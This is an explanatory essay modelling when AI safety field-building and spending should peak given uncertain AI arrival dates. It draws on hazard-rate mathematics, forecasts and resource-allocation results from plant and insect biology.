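# When AI safety effort should peak: field growth, mentoring and an uncertain arrival date

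## What an effort profile is and which quantities can peak

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. A researcher can spend the coming year working on an open problem in the field or training two people to work on such problems later. Funders and research institutes face the same choice on a larger scale. If advanced AI arrives within the year, research will have been the better choice, because the trainees will have contributed almost nothing. If it arrives in ten years, the trainees may have done nearly twenty years of work between them. The field has to choose before it knows the arrival date, so it needs a plan that covers many possible dates. An effort profile is such a plan. It specifies the amount of effort at each date, on the condition that advanced AI has not yet arrived.

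### Direct work, field-building and the deadline

Direct work is research, engineering or policy work that itself makes the arrival of AI safer. Field-building is the recruiting, training, mentoring and organising that make the field larger later. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, an hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work, yet most people with the right skills go into research or policy.

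Research and field-building overlap in practice. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students if she takes an interest in mentoring. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that direct work aimed at an early arrival of AI also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI comes late. A plan that counts each hour as only research or only field-building will therefore understate what research adds to the later field.

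Mentoring capacity is the number of newcomers the field can currently train each year to work independently. The researcher in the opening example can train two a year. Funding raises the field's capacity only slowly, because funders can pay for more course places much sooner than they can produce experienced supervisors. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes manage others out of necessity.

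The arrival date is the date after which safety work can no longer help. In his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return and argues that it may come years before any AI system holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its makers intend) and rival developers will soon build their own. In another, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. He also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case a single date is a simplification.

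Forecasts and models usually date an event other than the deadline. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) does too, but its model lets the user add a "fire alarm", a final period in which funders know that AGI is close and can still spend. An AGI forecast is therefore a proxy for the deadline, and the two may be years apart.

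### Arrival chances year by year

The arrival distribution, p(t), assigns a probability to each possible arrival date. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that AI has not arrived by date t. The hazard is the chance of arrival per year given that AI has not yet arrived, which equals p(t)/S(t). In the invented forecast below, S(t) is given for the start of each year, and 15% of the probability lies beyond year 6.

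| Year | Chance of arrival in that year, p(t) | Survival probability, S(t) | Hazard, p(t)/S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 4 | 16% | 52% | 31% |
| 5 | 12% | 36% | 33% |
| 6 | 9% | 24% | 38% |

From year 3 onwards, p(t) falls but the hazard keeps rising. The 9% for year 6 looks small seen from year 1, when AI could still arrive in any of the earlier years. If AI has not arrived by the start of year 6, those earlier possibilities are gone, and the same 9% is more than a third of the remaining probability. In general, the hazard rises from one year to the next if p(t) falls by a smaller proportion than the current hazard. For example, p(t) falls by a quarter between years 4 and 5, which is less than the year 4 hazard of 31%, so the hazard rises.

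The hazard can also fall. Cook and Corlouer give arrival a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided with a long tail of late dates, and *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* does the same. Under this distribution, the hazard starts near zero, keeps rising after the year in which p(t) is highest, and eventually declines, because a very long wait is evidence that the problem is harder than expected.

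The table can also be used to compare training with research in year 1. Training two people means giving up one year of research. If both then work independently from year 2, the expected return by the end of year 6 is twice the sum of the survival probabilities for years 2 to 6, or about 5.5 person-years. Training therefore adds more research time than it uses unless more than about four-fifths of that work would have happened without it. This calculation assumes that a newcomer's year is worth as much as an experienced researcher's, and that a year of work in year 6 is worth as much as one in year 1. Much of the disagreement about timing concerns the second assumption.

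### What "expected arrival date" means

People who give a single year for the arrival of AI may mean the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most likely single year, which is year 3 in the table. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Here it falls early in year 4, since 48% of the probability lies in the first three years. The mean is the probability-weighted average, and it depends heavily on the tail. If the 15% beyond year 6 falls on average in year 20, the mean is just under 6; if it falls on average in year 40, the mean is nearly 9. A forecaster who puts any probability on AI never arriving has no finite mean. From here on, an arrival date given as a single year is the median unless stated otherwise.

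The distinction has already caused public confusion. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, although his median had moved to 2028. By January 2026, his median for AGI was the end of 2030. Several newspapers then reported how far the forecast had slipped. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that they compared the old mode with new medians or with the output of a model run with median inputs. The median slipped by about a year less than readers would infer from the scenario's title.

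A planner who confuses the two measures makes the same mistake with effort. If the distribution of arrival dates has a long late tail, a field that aims its greatest effort at the modal year, thinking it is the halfway point, will peak before the actual halfway point.

### Three shapes

Suppose that a field has 160 units of effort to distribute over the six years of the table.

A front-loaded profile is highest near the start, for example 45, 38, 30, 22, 15, 10. It suits work that stays useful for a long time, because such work helps whenever AI arrives.

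A hump-shaped profile rises to a peak and then falls while AI has still not arrived, as in 15, 30, 45, 35, 22, 13. The fall must begin before arrival to count, because any plan for pre-arrival work stops when AI arrives. People might ease off early because the most likely years for arrival have passed or because they have run down their funds. The best plan in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* has this form. With a median arrival around 2050, spending in the model climbs to about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of that date, and the rate drops afterwards if AGI has not appeared.

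The remaining shape has no planned peak and rises until arrival: 10, 15, 22, 30, 38, 45. A field that keeps growing and keeps its people at work will tend towards this shape without anyone choosing it.

### Four quantities that can peak

"Effort" can refer to several quantities, and each can change differently over time within one plan. Suppose an imaginary field starts with 100 people, every field-builder brings in one new colleague a year, and nobody leaves. In year 1, 50 people work on field-building, followed by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 in later years. The rest do direct work, and their number grows from 50 to 100, 160, 210, 250 and 280. Field-building effort is highest in the first two years while direct work rises throughout, so advocates of "effort now" and "effort later" could both endorse this plan.

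Money is a spendable resource, meaning that it grows if left alone and is used up when spent. A researcher's time can't be saved in the same way, because an idle year is lost. In the comments on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the author noted that nobody can store labour except by turning it into money and back again, often at a loss. A commenter replied that recruiting resembles investment, since it uses some labour now to have more later. The author agreed, but added that most researchers who work this year will still be there next year. The pool of people assigned to research should therefore shrink by perhaps 3% a year through retirement and departures, whereas money assigned to research disappears at once.

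Goodwill is closer to money than to labour because spending it can use it up. Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model around a stock of things that grow, including skills, people, some kinds of knowledge, and trust. In this model, funders spend the stock on things that are immediately useful but soon lose their value, such as fitting safety ideas to current systems or asking favours of AI developers and policymakers. Cook and Corlouer call this spending "crunching", and a crunch is a period when a field quickly spends its accumulated capacity on direct work. Putting people and favours in one stock keeps the mathematics manageable but obscures a difference between them, since a policymaker may not grant the same favour twice, while a researcher who has had a hard year can usually work another one.

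Many spending figures are shares of a fund, and the share can peak before the amount spent does. A fund of \$1,000 million that pays out 5% spends \$50 million. If it grows to \$1,500 million and cuts the rate to 4%, it spends \$60 million.

### Planned and expected effort

Expected effort is planned effort multiplied by the survival probability. It is the average amount of work a field will do at each date, taken over all possible AI arrival dates, and it can peak when planned effort does not. Multiplying the rising profile of 10, 15, 22, 30, 38 and 45 by the survival column of the table gives 10, 13.5, 15.8, 15.6, 13.7 and 10.8. Expected effort therefore peaks in year 3, even though nobody who follows the plan ever reduces their work. From year 3 to year 4, planned effort grows by 36%, but AI arrives in 28% of the cases where it had not yet arrived, and 1.36 times 0.72 is slightly less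 than one. In continuous time, the peak comes when the growth rate of planned effort equals the hazard.

The same multiplication gives the amount of each plan a field can expect to carry out. Of the 160 planned units, the front-loaded profile delivers about 120 on average, the hump-shaped one 104 and the rising one 79. This doesn't prove that the front-loaded plan is best, because a small field cannot supply 45 units in its first year just by deciding to, and a field that grows first may be able to supply far more than 160 units in total. The value of a unit of work also depends on when it is done. The useful work the field has accumulated by the moment of arrival is what counts, which is why Cook and Corlouer weight the chance of success at each date by p(t) in the quantity they maximise.

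Confusing planned effort with expected effort can make a sound result look absurd. In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the heaviest crunching begins after the modal arrival date in every case they ran. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it refuted the model. The schedule is conditional, so funders reach the late peak only if the modal year passes without AGI. The peak seems perverse if it is read as a prediction of when most work will happen. It is still fair to ask whether funders should save that much for it, and the answer depends on how fast the saved capacity grows compared with how fast p(t) falls.

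### Three views and what divides them

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that early labour should go mostly into growing the field, self-improvement and finding the right direction, and that most direct work should wait until the dangers are easier to see. The case for doing research early is that lasting results accumulate and AI may arrive before a larger field exists. Cook and Corlouer's main model supports this case. Based on it, they recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year, when they thought the community was spending at most 3%. Those who favour a late peak would build up money, trust and skill, use them in a period of intense work around the dates when AI is likely to arrive, and cut back if those dates pass without it.

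The views differ on three facts. One is how fast a field can grow when newcomers need mentors. Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred later hours, and a much lower figure would remove most of the reason to wait. Another is shelf life, or how long a piece of direct work stays useful. In year 1 of a long wait, it makes sense to do research that will last for decades, but not research that will be obsolete in two years.

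The last is how the hazard rises, and the newest evidence on this conflicts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They rely on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems can reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. The two analyses measure different things at different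 companies, so both sets of figures could be accurate, but they imply very different hazards for a planner. Lifland and colleagues put more than half of the probability for their milestone in a single year, which leaves little time for anyone recruited now to finish training.

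## A model of a growing field with an uncertain arrival date

Forecasters who disagree about the hazard should also disagree about how best to spread effort over time, and a small model shows how the two are connected. It contains a fund that can be spent and a group of people who can do direct work or train others. The model's peak rule gives the date when spending from the fund stops rising, and its switching rule gives the date when people should move from field-building to direct work.

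The model simplifies published ones, none of which has exactly this form. The fund comes from Cook and Corlouer's main model, but leaves out the fire alarm and most of the forty or so adjustable inputs. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020) added people to a model of this kind, dividing a movement's members between direct work, recruitment and earning money. Biologists have long studied a very similar problem in annual plants, which have a single season to grow leaves and then set seed.

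The model's largest simplification is to assume that the chance of a safe arrival rises in proportion to the useful work the field has done. This can't hold without limit, since no probability exceeds 100%, but it is reasonable for an effort too small to change that chance much. The assumption also keeps the derivations short, because the value of one piece of work doesn't depend on how much other work exists.

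### What a piece of work is worth

Work done at date t helps only if AI arrives after t, and the work may have lost some of its value by then. Let δ (delta) be the rate at which work goes out of date. If δ is 5% a year, work keeps about 61% of its value after ten years. Cook and Corlouer guessed 3% a year for safety research and 25% a year for influence over AI developers.

If AI arrives at a later date s, work done at t retains a fraction e^(−δ(s − t)) of its original value. Multiplying that fraction by the chance of arrival at s, and adding up over all later dates, gives the expected value of a unit of work done at t:

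w(t) = ∫ p(s) e^(−δ(s − t)) ds, with s running from t onward

A planner could get the same total by going through each possible arrival date and counting the work that would still be useful then. Assigning the value to the date of the work is more convenient, because the planner can choose when to work but not when AI arrives.

If work never goes out of date, the exponential term is always one and w(t) is simply the survival probability S(t). If work goes out of date almost at once, only arrivals immediately after t count, and w(t) is proportional to p(t). In the invented six-year forecast used earlier, a unit of durable work done at the start of year 2 has a 90% chance of being useful, while a unit that is useful only in the year it is done has an 18% chance. The figure for work that loses half its value each year is about 34%.

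### The peak rule

Let K be the size of the fund, r its annual rate of return and x the amount spent per year. Writing K′ for the rate at which K changes,

K′ = rK − x

Spending at rate x produces work at rate x^η, where η (eta) is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. If η is 0.5, doubling spending raises output by 41%. Cook and Corlouer guessed 0.3 for research, which makes the gain 23%. The planner wants to maximize the total of w(t) × x^η over time.

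To find the best plan, compare the last dollar spent now with the last dollar spent slightly later. One more dollar now buys η x^(η − 1) units of work, and each unit is worth w(t). A dollar kept for later will have grown at rate r. If the plan is already the best one, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so the value of the last dollar spent must fall at exactly the rate r at which saved dollars grow. That value changes at the rate w′/w because the work becomes worth more or less, and at the rate −(1 − η)x′/x because higher spending runs into diminishing returns. Setting the sum of the two equal to −r and rearranging gives

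x′/x = (r + w′/w) / (1 − η)

Spending therefore rises as long as the value of work falls more slowly than the fund grows, and it peaks when the two rates are equal (the peak rule). The date of the peak does not depend on η. The more slowly returns diminish, the more the best plan concentrates spending around the peak.

For work that never goes out of date, w is S, and S falls at a rate equal to the hazard. Spending peaks when the hazard equals r, the return on saved money. A funder who waits a year earns a year's return but gets no benefit from the saved money if AI arrives during that year. If the return is 8%, waiting is better when the hazard is 3% but worse once the hazard passes 8%.

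For work that goes out of date immediately, w follows p(t), and spending peaks when p(t) is falling at rate r, which is always after the mode. At the mode, p(t) is momentarily flat, so arrival a little later is almost exactly as likely as arrival now, and unspent money will have grown in the meantime. The funder should keep increasing the budget until p(t) falls fast enough to cancel that growth.

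The table shows both versions for the six-year forecast, with an 8% return and η = 0.5. Each row gives spending as a percentage of the highest annual spending in that row.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that never dates | 100 | 94 | 71 | 43 | 24 | 12 |
| Work useful only in the year it is done | 18 | 69 | 100 | 75 | 49 | 32 |

The hazard in year 1 is already 10%, so the durable row falls from the start. The same forecast, fund and returns produce a front-loaded profile for durable work and a hump-shaped one for the other kind.

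Most work falls between these extremes. Later work has less time to age before AI arrives, which raises its value, but AI is also more likely to arrive before the work is done, which lowers it. In symbols, w′ = δw − p. Substituting this into the peak rule shows that spending peaks when p/w equals r + δ, whatever the shelf life. If the arrival date follows a bell curve, a shorter shelf life always means a later peak. With a curve centred 15 years from now, a standard deviation of 5 years and a return of 8%, spending on work that never dates peaks after about 11 years. At Cook and Corlouer's depreciation rates, the peak comes after about 12 years for research (3%) and about 14 and a half years for influence (25%). For work that dates at once, it comes after 17 years.

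The rule locates a peak only if the hazard is rising when it crosses r. Under a long-tailed forecast such as the log-normal, the hazard eventually declines. If it falls back below r, planned spending on durable work stops falling and starts to rise again.

### The switching rule

Let N be the number of people in the field and u the share of them doing direct work. The rest train newcomers. If everyone trained, the field would grow at rate g. With only a share 1 − u training,

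N′ = g(1 − u)N

Direct work is done at rate uN and never becomes outdated, so each unit done at time t is worth S(t). In the model, recruits contribute from their first day. Real newcomers need time to train, and any such delay makes the best switching time earlier.

Consider one person-year at a date when AI has not yet arrived. Spent on direct work, it yields one unit. Spent on training, it yields g new people, and each of them can do one unit of direct work a year until AI arrives. If the expected remaining time is m years, training yields gm units. Training is better while gm is greater than one, and direct work is better once gm has fallen below one for good. The field should switch when the expected remaining time equals 1/g, where

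m(t) = (S(s) added up over all dates s from t onward) / S(t)

One person needs 1/g years to train one other, and the switch to direct work should come when the time left before AI arrives is, on average, just that long. At 20% growth that is five years, so a planner who is confident that AI will arrive sooner should put everyone on direct work now.

The best plan in the model is an abrupt change because the tenth person to move to direct work produces as much as the first. Whatever is best for one person is therefore best for all of them.

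The simplest case is a known arrival date. With 15 years to go and 20% growth, the field grows for ten years, to about 7.4 times its original size, and then switches to direct work for the last five. The next table gives the total direct work for several switching dates, for a field that starts with one person.

| Years of growth before the switch | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
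| Total direct work by year 15 | 15 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 33 | 16 |

Growth raises the total from 15 units to about 37. Switching two years too early or too late reduces that total by about 10% or less. Switching four years early reduces it by about a fifth, while switching four years late reduces it by more than half. If AI arrives in year 10 instead, a field that followed the best plan for year 15 will have done no direct work.

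After the switch, direct work stays level, because working does not use up people the way spending runs down a fund. The growth equation can be rewritten as N′ = gN − g(uN), which has the same form as the equation for the fund, with g as the rate of return. However, a field can put at most all of its people on direct work, which stops growth without shrinking the field, like a fund that can spend its interest but not its principal. Planned direct work by people therefore rises and then levels off. A hump-shaped profile requires either a resource that can be spent or people who leave.

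Departures change the figures only slightly. If 3% of people leave the field each year, each recruit supplies a little less work, and the switch for a known date moves from 5 years before the end to about 5.4. After the switch, direct work declines by 3% a year.

Uncertainty about the date changes much more. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 30 years, so the average wait is still 15 years. After t years without AI, the expected remaining time is half of what remains of the 30 years. The best plan is to grow until year 20, when the expected remaining time is five years. The expected total is then about 91 units, compared with 49 for switching at year 10 and 15 for no growth. In two cases out of three, however, AI arrives before year 20 and the field has done no direct work. The high average comes entirely from the other third of cases, in which a field more than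 fifty times its original size works until AI arrives.

The switching rule also depends on the expected remaining time, so two forecasters who agree on every probability for the next six years can reach opposite plans if they disagree about later years. If the 15% of probability beyond year 6 in the six-year forecast falls on average in year 8, the expected remaining time at the start is about four years, and a field growing at 20% should do direct work immediately. If it falls on average in year 20, the expected remaining time starts at nearly six years and never drops below five, so the field would still be growing at the start of year 6, by which time AI has arrived in about three-quarters of cases.

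### A hazard that never changes

Some planners assume a constant hazard, h. The peak rule for the fund then becomes

x′/x = (r − h) / (1 − η)

There is no peak, because spending rises forever if the return exceeds the hazard and falls from the first day if the hazard exceeds the return. With a return of 8%, η at one half and a hazard of 10%, the funder spends 12% of the fund in the first year and cuts the budget by about 4% a year. At a hazard of 8%, the funder spends exactly the return and the budget stays level. At 5%, the funder spends 2% of the fund each year and the budget grows by 6% a year.

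Sempere's formula for the growth of direct spending reduces to the same expression if wages do not rise, although he measured diminishing returns differently. His examples assume a hazard of 0.5% a year, which is very low for anyone who expects AI within decades. He noted that leaving out existential risks might make his plans too patient.

If the hazard is constant, shelf life has no effect on timing. Work that goes out of date quickly loses the same proportion of its value whenever the field does it, so all dates remain equally attractive. The argument that short-lived work should wait therefore depends on a changing hazard.

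The claim that spending rises forever also requires the hazard to be above a minimum. Postponing an entire spending plan by one year lets the fund grow by 8%, which raises output by about 4% when η is one half. If the hazard is below 4%, this gain exceeds the risk of losing everything, and the same is true every year after. Every plan is then worse than the same plan started later, but never spending achieves nothing, so no plan is best. In general, a best plan exists only if h is greater than η times r.

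People also raise a more severe form of this difficulty. Under a constant hazard h, the expected remaining time is always 1/h. If the hazard exceeds the growth rate, the field should do direct work from the start. If growth is faster, gm never falls to one, so the field never switches from recruiting to direct work. For example, a field growing at 20% and facing a hazard of 10% would recruit until AI arrived.

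Sempere called this trap a Satan's apple, after a puzzle that the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discussed in 2004. Building a movement for another year always beats stopping now, but building forever is worse than stopping at any date. The philosophers' answer was to choose some large finite number of years and stick to it. Sempere assumed diminishing returns to recruitment partly to avoid the problem. Even so, the ratio of direct workers to recruiters in his model tends to zero over the very long run, although the number of direct workers keeps growing. In his simulations of the nearer term, the share of members doing direct work peaks and then declines as more of them earn money instead, while recruiters settle at about 0.5% of the movement.

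For AI safety, the trap is a reason to distrust a model that holds both the growth rate and the hazard fixed. No field can grow at 20% for a century, and few forecasters think the hazard will stay flat as AI systems improve. With slower growth or a rising hazard, the switch has a definite date again, so estimating growth and the hazard is more important than refining the rule.

### The same rule in plants and insects

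An annual plant can use the products of photosynthesis to grow leaves and roots, which make further growth possible, or flowers and seeds, which do not. In the model, leaves correspond to people, seeds to direct work and the end of the season to the arrival of AI. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) gives the established result for a season of known length. The plant should put everything into leaves, then switch entirely to reproduction when its relative growth rate, added up over the rest of the season, equals one. With a steady growth rate g, the switch comes when the remaining time is 1/g. The result also covers growth that speeds up or slows down, so the relevant rate for a safety field is its future growth, and past growth matters only as evidence about that.

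Johansson and Bolmgren compared this optimum with a common method of predicting when plants will flower, which assumes that flowering starts once accumulated warmth reaches a fixed total. The two agree if the total warmth of the season is the same every year. In a warmer season, the method predicts earlier flowering because the plant reaches the fixed total sooner, but the optimum is later because the plant would do better to keep growing for longer.

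A safety field that plans to start direct work once it reaches a certain size would make the same mistake. With 15 years to go and 20% growth, the right size for the switch is 7.4 times the starting size. If growth turns out to be 30%, the field reaches that size after less than seven years, but the best time to switch is after almost twelve. Switching at the original target size yields about 62 units of direct work instead of 110. *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* reports the corresponding behaviour in plants. The model predicts late flowering where light and moisture are plentiful and early flowering in the dark, and real annual plants behave in much the same way.

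Macevicz and Oster applied the idea to insects in 1976. Many wasps, bumblebees and small solitary-looking bees live in colonies that last one season. Workers can raise either more workers or the queens and males that reproduce, known as sexuals. As *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007) restates the model, the best plan for a season of fixed length is to raise only workers until a certain date, then only sexuals. That date depends on season length, worker productivity and worker mortality. After the switch, the number of workers declines because the colony no longer replaces those that die, as a field shrinks when it loses members.

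The thesis *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* places the switch about one generation before the end of the season, which matches the interpretation of 1/g as the time one person needs to train another. The thesis used the model to explain the colonies of two wasp species, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*, which do switch suddenly.

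*Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* lists other species, among them wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees, whose colonies shift gradually from producing workers to producing sexuals. In colonies of the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* near Würzburg in Germany, the two overlapped for about 11 of roughly 50 days of foraging. The sharp switch is therefore a result for a simplified colony, and biologists have spent decades working out which simplification fails. Their answers are useful to anyone who doubts that a whole research field should change what it does on a single date.

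### When a gradual change is better

Johansson and Bolmgren credit King and Roughgarden (1982), in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants*, with showing that when the length of the season varies, a plant may do best by growing leaves and seeds at the same time. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that a sharp switch from leaves to seeds is still best in a random environment if natural selection favours the highest average yield, but a long period of mixed growth is best if it favours the highest average logarithm of the yield. The mixed plan produces fewer seeds on average, but its yield varies less and its risk of extinction is lower.

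Biologists use the logarithm because growth multiplies across generations, so a single year without seeds can end a line of plants, however well it did in other years. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) connects the choice of measure to how closely the lifetimes of individual plants are correlated. The simple average is the right measure when plants of one type die at unrelated times, because the survivors make up for the rest, but the logarithm is better when a single frost kills them all.

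This argument does not carry over directly to AI. Arrival happens once, and a planner who wants the greatest chance of a safe arrival should maximise the average chance, however much the amount of work varies. Any reason to mix direct work with field-building has to come from how the chance of success depends on the amount of work. In the 30-year example, the best plan has a two-thirds chance of producing no direct work and a one-third chance of producing a very large amount. That is sensible only if 500 units of work improve the chance of success a hundred times as much as 5 units.

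If additional work helps less and less, the planner should start earlier and do both for a time. Koshkin and colleagues solved this problem for a family of payoffs. In their version, the season is equally likely to end at any moment within a certain period, and the payoff is averaged over the possible endings. When the payoff is proportional to the total yield and the growth rate is steady, the plant switches once, at 2/g before the last possible date. This matches the switching rule, since the expected remaining time is then 1/g. At 20% growth, the switch comes ten years before the last possible date.

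If the payoff rises as the square root of the yield, the final phase of pure reproduction begins 12.5 years before the last possible end date, or about 14 years before it if the payoff is logarithmic. This phase follows a mixed period of growth and reproduction, in which the share going to reproduction steadily increases. For the logarithmic payoff, their results guarantee a mixed period at this growth rate if the possible end dates span more than about 17 years. They also proved that no mixed period occurs when the payoff accelerates as the yield rises.

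Cook and Corlouer assumed an S-shaped payoff, which accelerates at first and then levels off. A field that is far from solving the problem would be on the accelerating part, where concentrating effort late can be worth the risk. A field that already has most of what it needs would be on the part that levels off, where an early start and a mixture are safer. Neither plant biology result covers the whole curve, and nobody knows which part describes AI safety today.

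The sweat bees provide a test of whether an uncertain end date explains gradual change in practice. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* estimated from weather and flowering records that the foraging season varies by about 5 days around its average of 50. Even with the logarithmic measure, moderate variation like this only made the best switch earlier. Depending on the assumed distribution, the model predicted either no overlap or an overlap of under 5 days, but the observed overlap was 11 days. A gradual change became the best plan only under extreme variation.

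This is because a sharp switch already provides some insurance. On the paper's figures for survival and productivity, the best switch comes eight or nine days before the average end of the season, so a colony still produces some sexuals if the season ends several days early. A safety field has much less protection. At 20% growth, the corresponding final phase lasts five years, whereas the Metaculus forecast that Cook and Corlouer used in 2022 put the middle half of its probability between 2030 and 2072. A planner with that forecast faces extreme variation compared with the bees, so the case for doing some direct work from early on is stronger.

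Two other explanations for gradual change don't require uncertainty. One is that direct work may have diminishing returns of its own. *Optimal time--energy allocation* found that raising workers and sexuals together can be best if extra resources produce less and less, and *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants* reaches a similar conclusion about plants. A research field has diminishing returns of this kind if its most promising problems can each absorb only a few people. Some of its members should then work on those problems while others are still recruiting.

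The other explanation is that colony growth has limits. A queen can lay only so many eggs a day, and workers in several species of sweat bee become less productive as the colony grows. *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* considers such limits a more likely cause of the 11-day overlap than variable seasons. Once a colony has enough workers to raise all the queen's eggs, more workers cannot speed up its growth. The number of experienced supervisors limits a research field's growth in a similar way. If 100 people want to train newcomers but only 30 are able to, the other 70 lose nothing by doing direct work immediately, even when the expected remaining time is far longer than 1/g.

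## The case for growing the field first

Under the switching rule, a whole field moves from field-building to direct work on a single date. People who argue for growing the field first favor a looser version. They would do most of the field-building early and increase direct work as the early recruits move into research and policy.

Toby Ord set out this view in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wrote about existential risk in general, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI as his main example. Several people who later took up the question were thinking of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Their results apply to AI safety only to the extent that the field and the movement grow in similar ways.

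### Ord's argument about early and late labour

Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that she had worked on an unimportant part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases she made no mistake, but she would have achieved more by waiting until she could see which work was needed. Ord called this problem nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to reduce it, which on its own is a reason to do all the work late.

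Ord then listed the kinds of labour that are worth more early. One is course setting, which means noticing that a movement is heading the wrong way and changing direction. If people are training specialists in one risk when they should be building general skills, each year of delay wastes more effort. Another kind is self-improvement, such as education, better organisation or political influence. Here he counted only lasting gains that need little upkeep, and he gave particular weight to lowering the risk that a movement collapses.

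Later writers developed the growth part of the argument most. Money in a bank or the stock market might double in two or three decades, but Ord thought movement-building could produce double-digit annual growth until the people who were easiest to reach had joined. His estimate of a hundred later hours for each early hour depends on this kind of growth.

The previous section's model lets us check what that estimate requires. If AI arrives in exactly T years and the field follows the best plan, an hour of training now produces e^(gT − 1) hours of direct work, provided T is at least 1/g. If T is shorter, it produces only gT hours.

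| Years until a known arrival | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours gained per hour of training, 10% growth | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Hours gained per hour of training, 20% growth | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 403 |

A hundred hours requires growth of about 22% a year for 25 years, or 16% a year for 35. Both rates are in the range Ord considered, but the growth has to last for most of that period, and he expected it to level off. He suggested that a movement near its plateau should treat growth as a single lasting improvement, like a fundraiser whose income rises from \$10,000 a year to \$1,000,000 and stays there.

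Ord based the length of the wait on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The right-hand side of the table is irrelevant to anyone who accepts the 2027 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

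Ord also thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early labour spent on growth or a better direction produces ten times as much value. These are guesses, but nearsightedness has little effect on the date of the switch. If research becomes steadily more productive as the danger gets clearer, improving tenfold over 25 years, then at 20% growth the best time to switch moves from five years before a known arrival to about four. Most of the case for waiting therefore depends on the growth rate.

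Some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can begin, so adding people at the end will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, though he did not claim that research on a new kind of risk would be as quick.

He advised building general-purpose resources first, including money, influence and advocates, because people can later apply them to whatever the final steps turn out to be. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades from movement-building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

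### When a movement is too large for recruiting to be the best use of time

Ord's argument needs an account of when growth stops being the better choice. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, supplied one that describes each person by two quantities, awareness (how much they know about a movement) and inclination (how favourably they see it). Publicity raises awareness and advocacy improves inclination. Direct work can also change both, so each activity has an immediate effect and an effect on the movement's later size.

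Cotton-Barratt concluded that effects on growth should be a key consideration for a young movement, while direct work is usually better for a mature one. A simple growth curve shows why. Suppose a movement grows at 20% a year while it is small and levels off at 10,000 members. An additional recruit makes the movement reach each later size slightly sooner. The long-run gain in person-years is the final size divided by the current size, then divided by the 20% growth rate. A recruit therefore adds about 500 person-years when the movement has 100 members, 50 when it has 1,000, and fewer than six when it has 9,000. These figures assume that AI arrives long after the movement has levelled off. If AI arrives earlier, all three gains are smaller, and the gain at 100 members falls the most.

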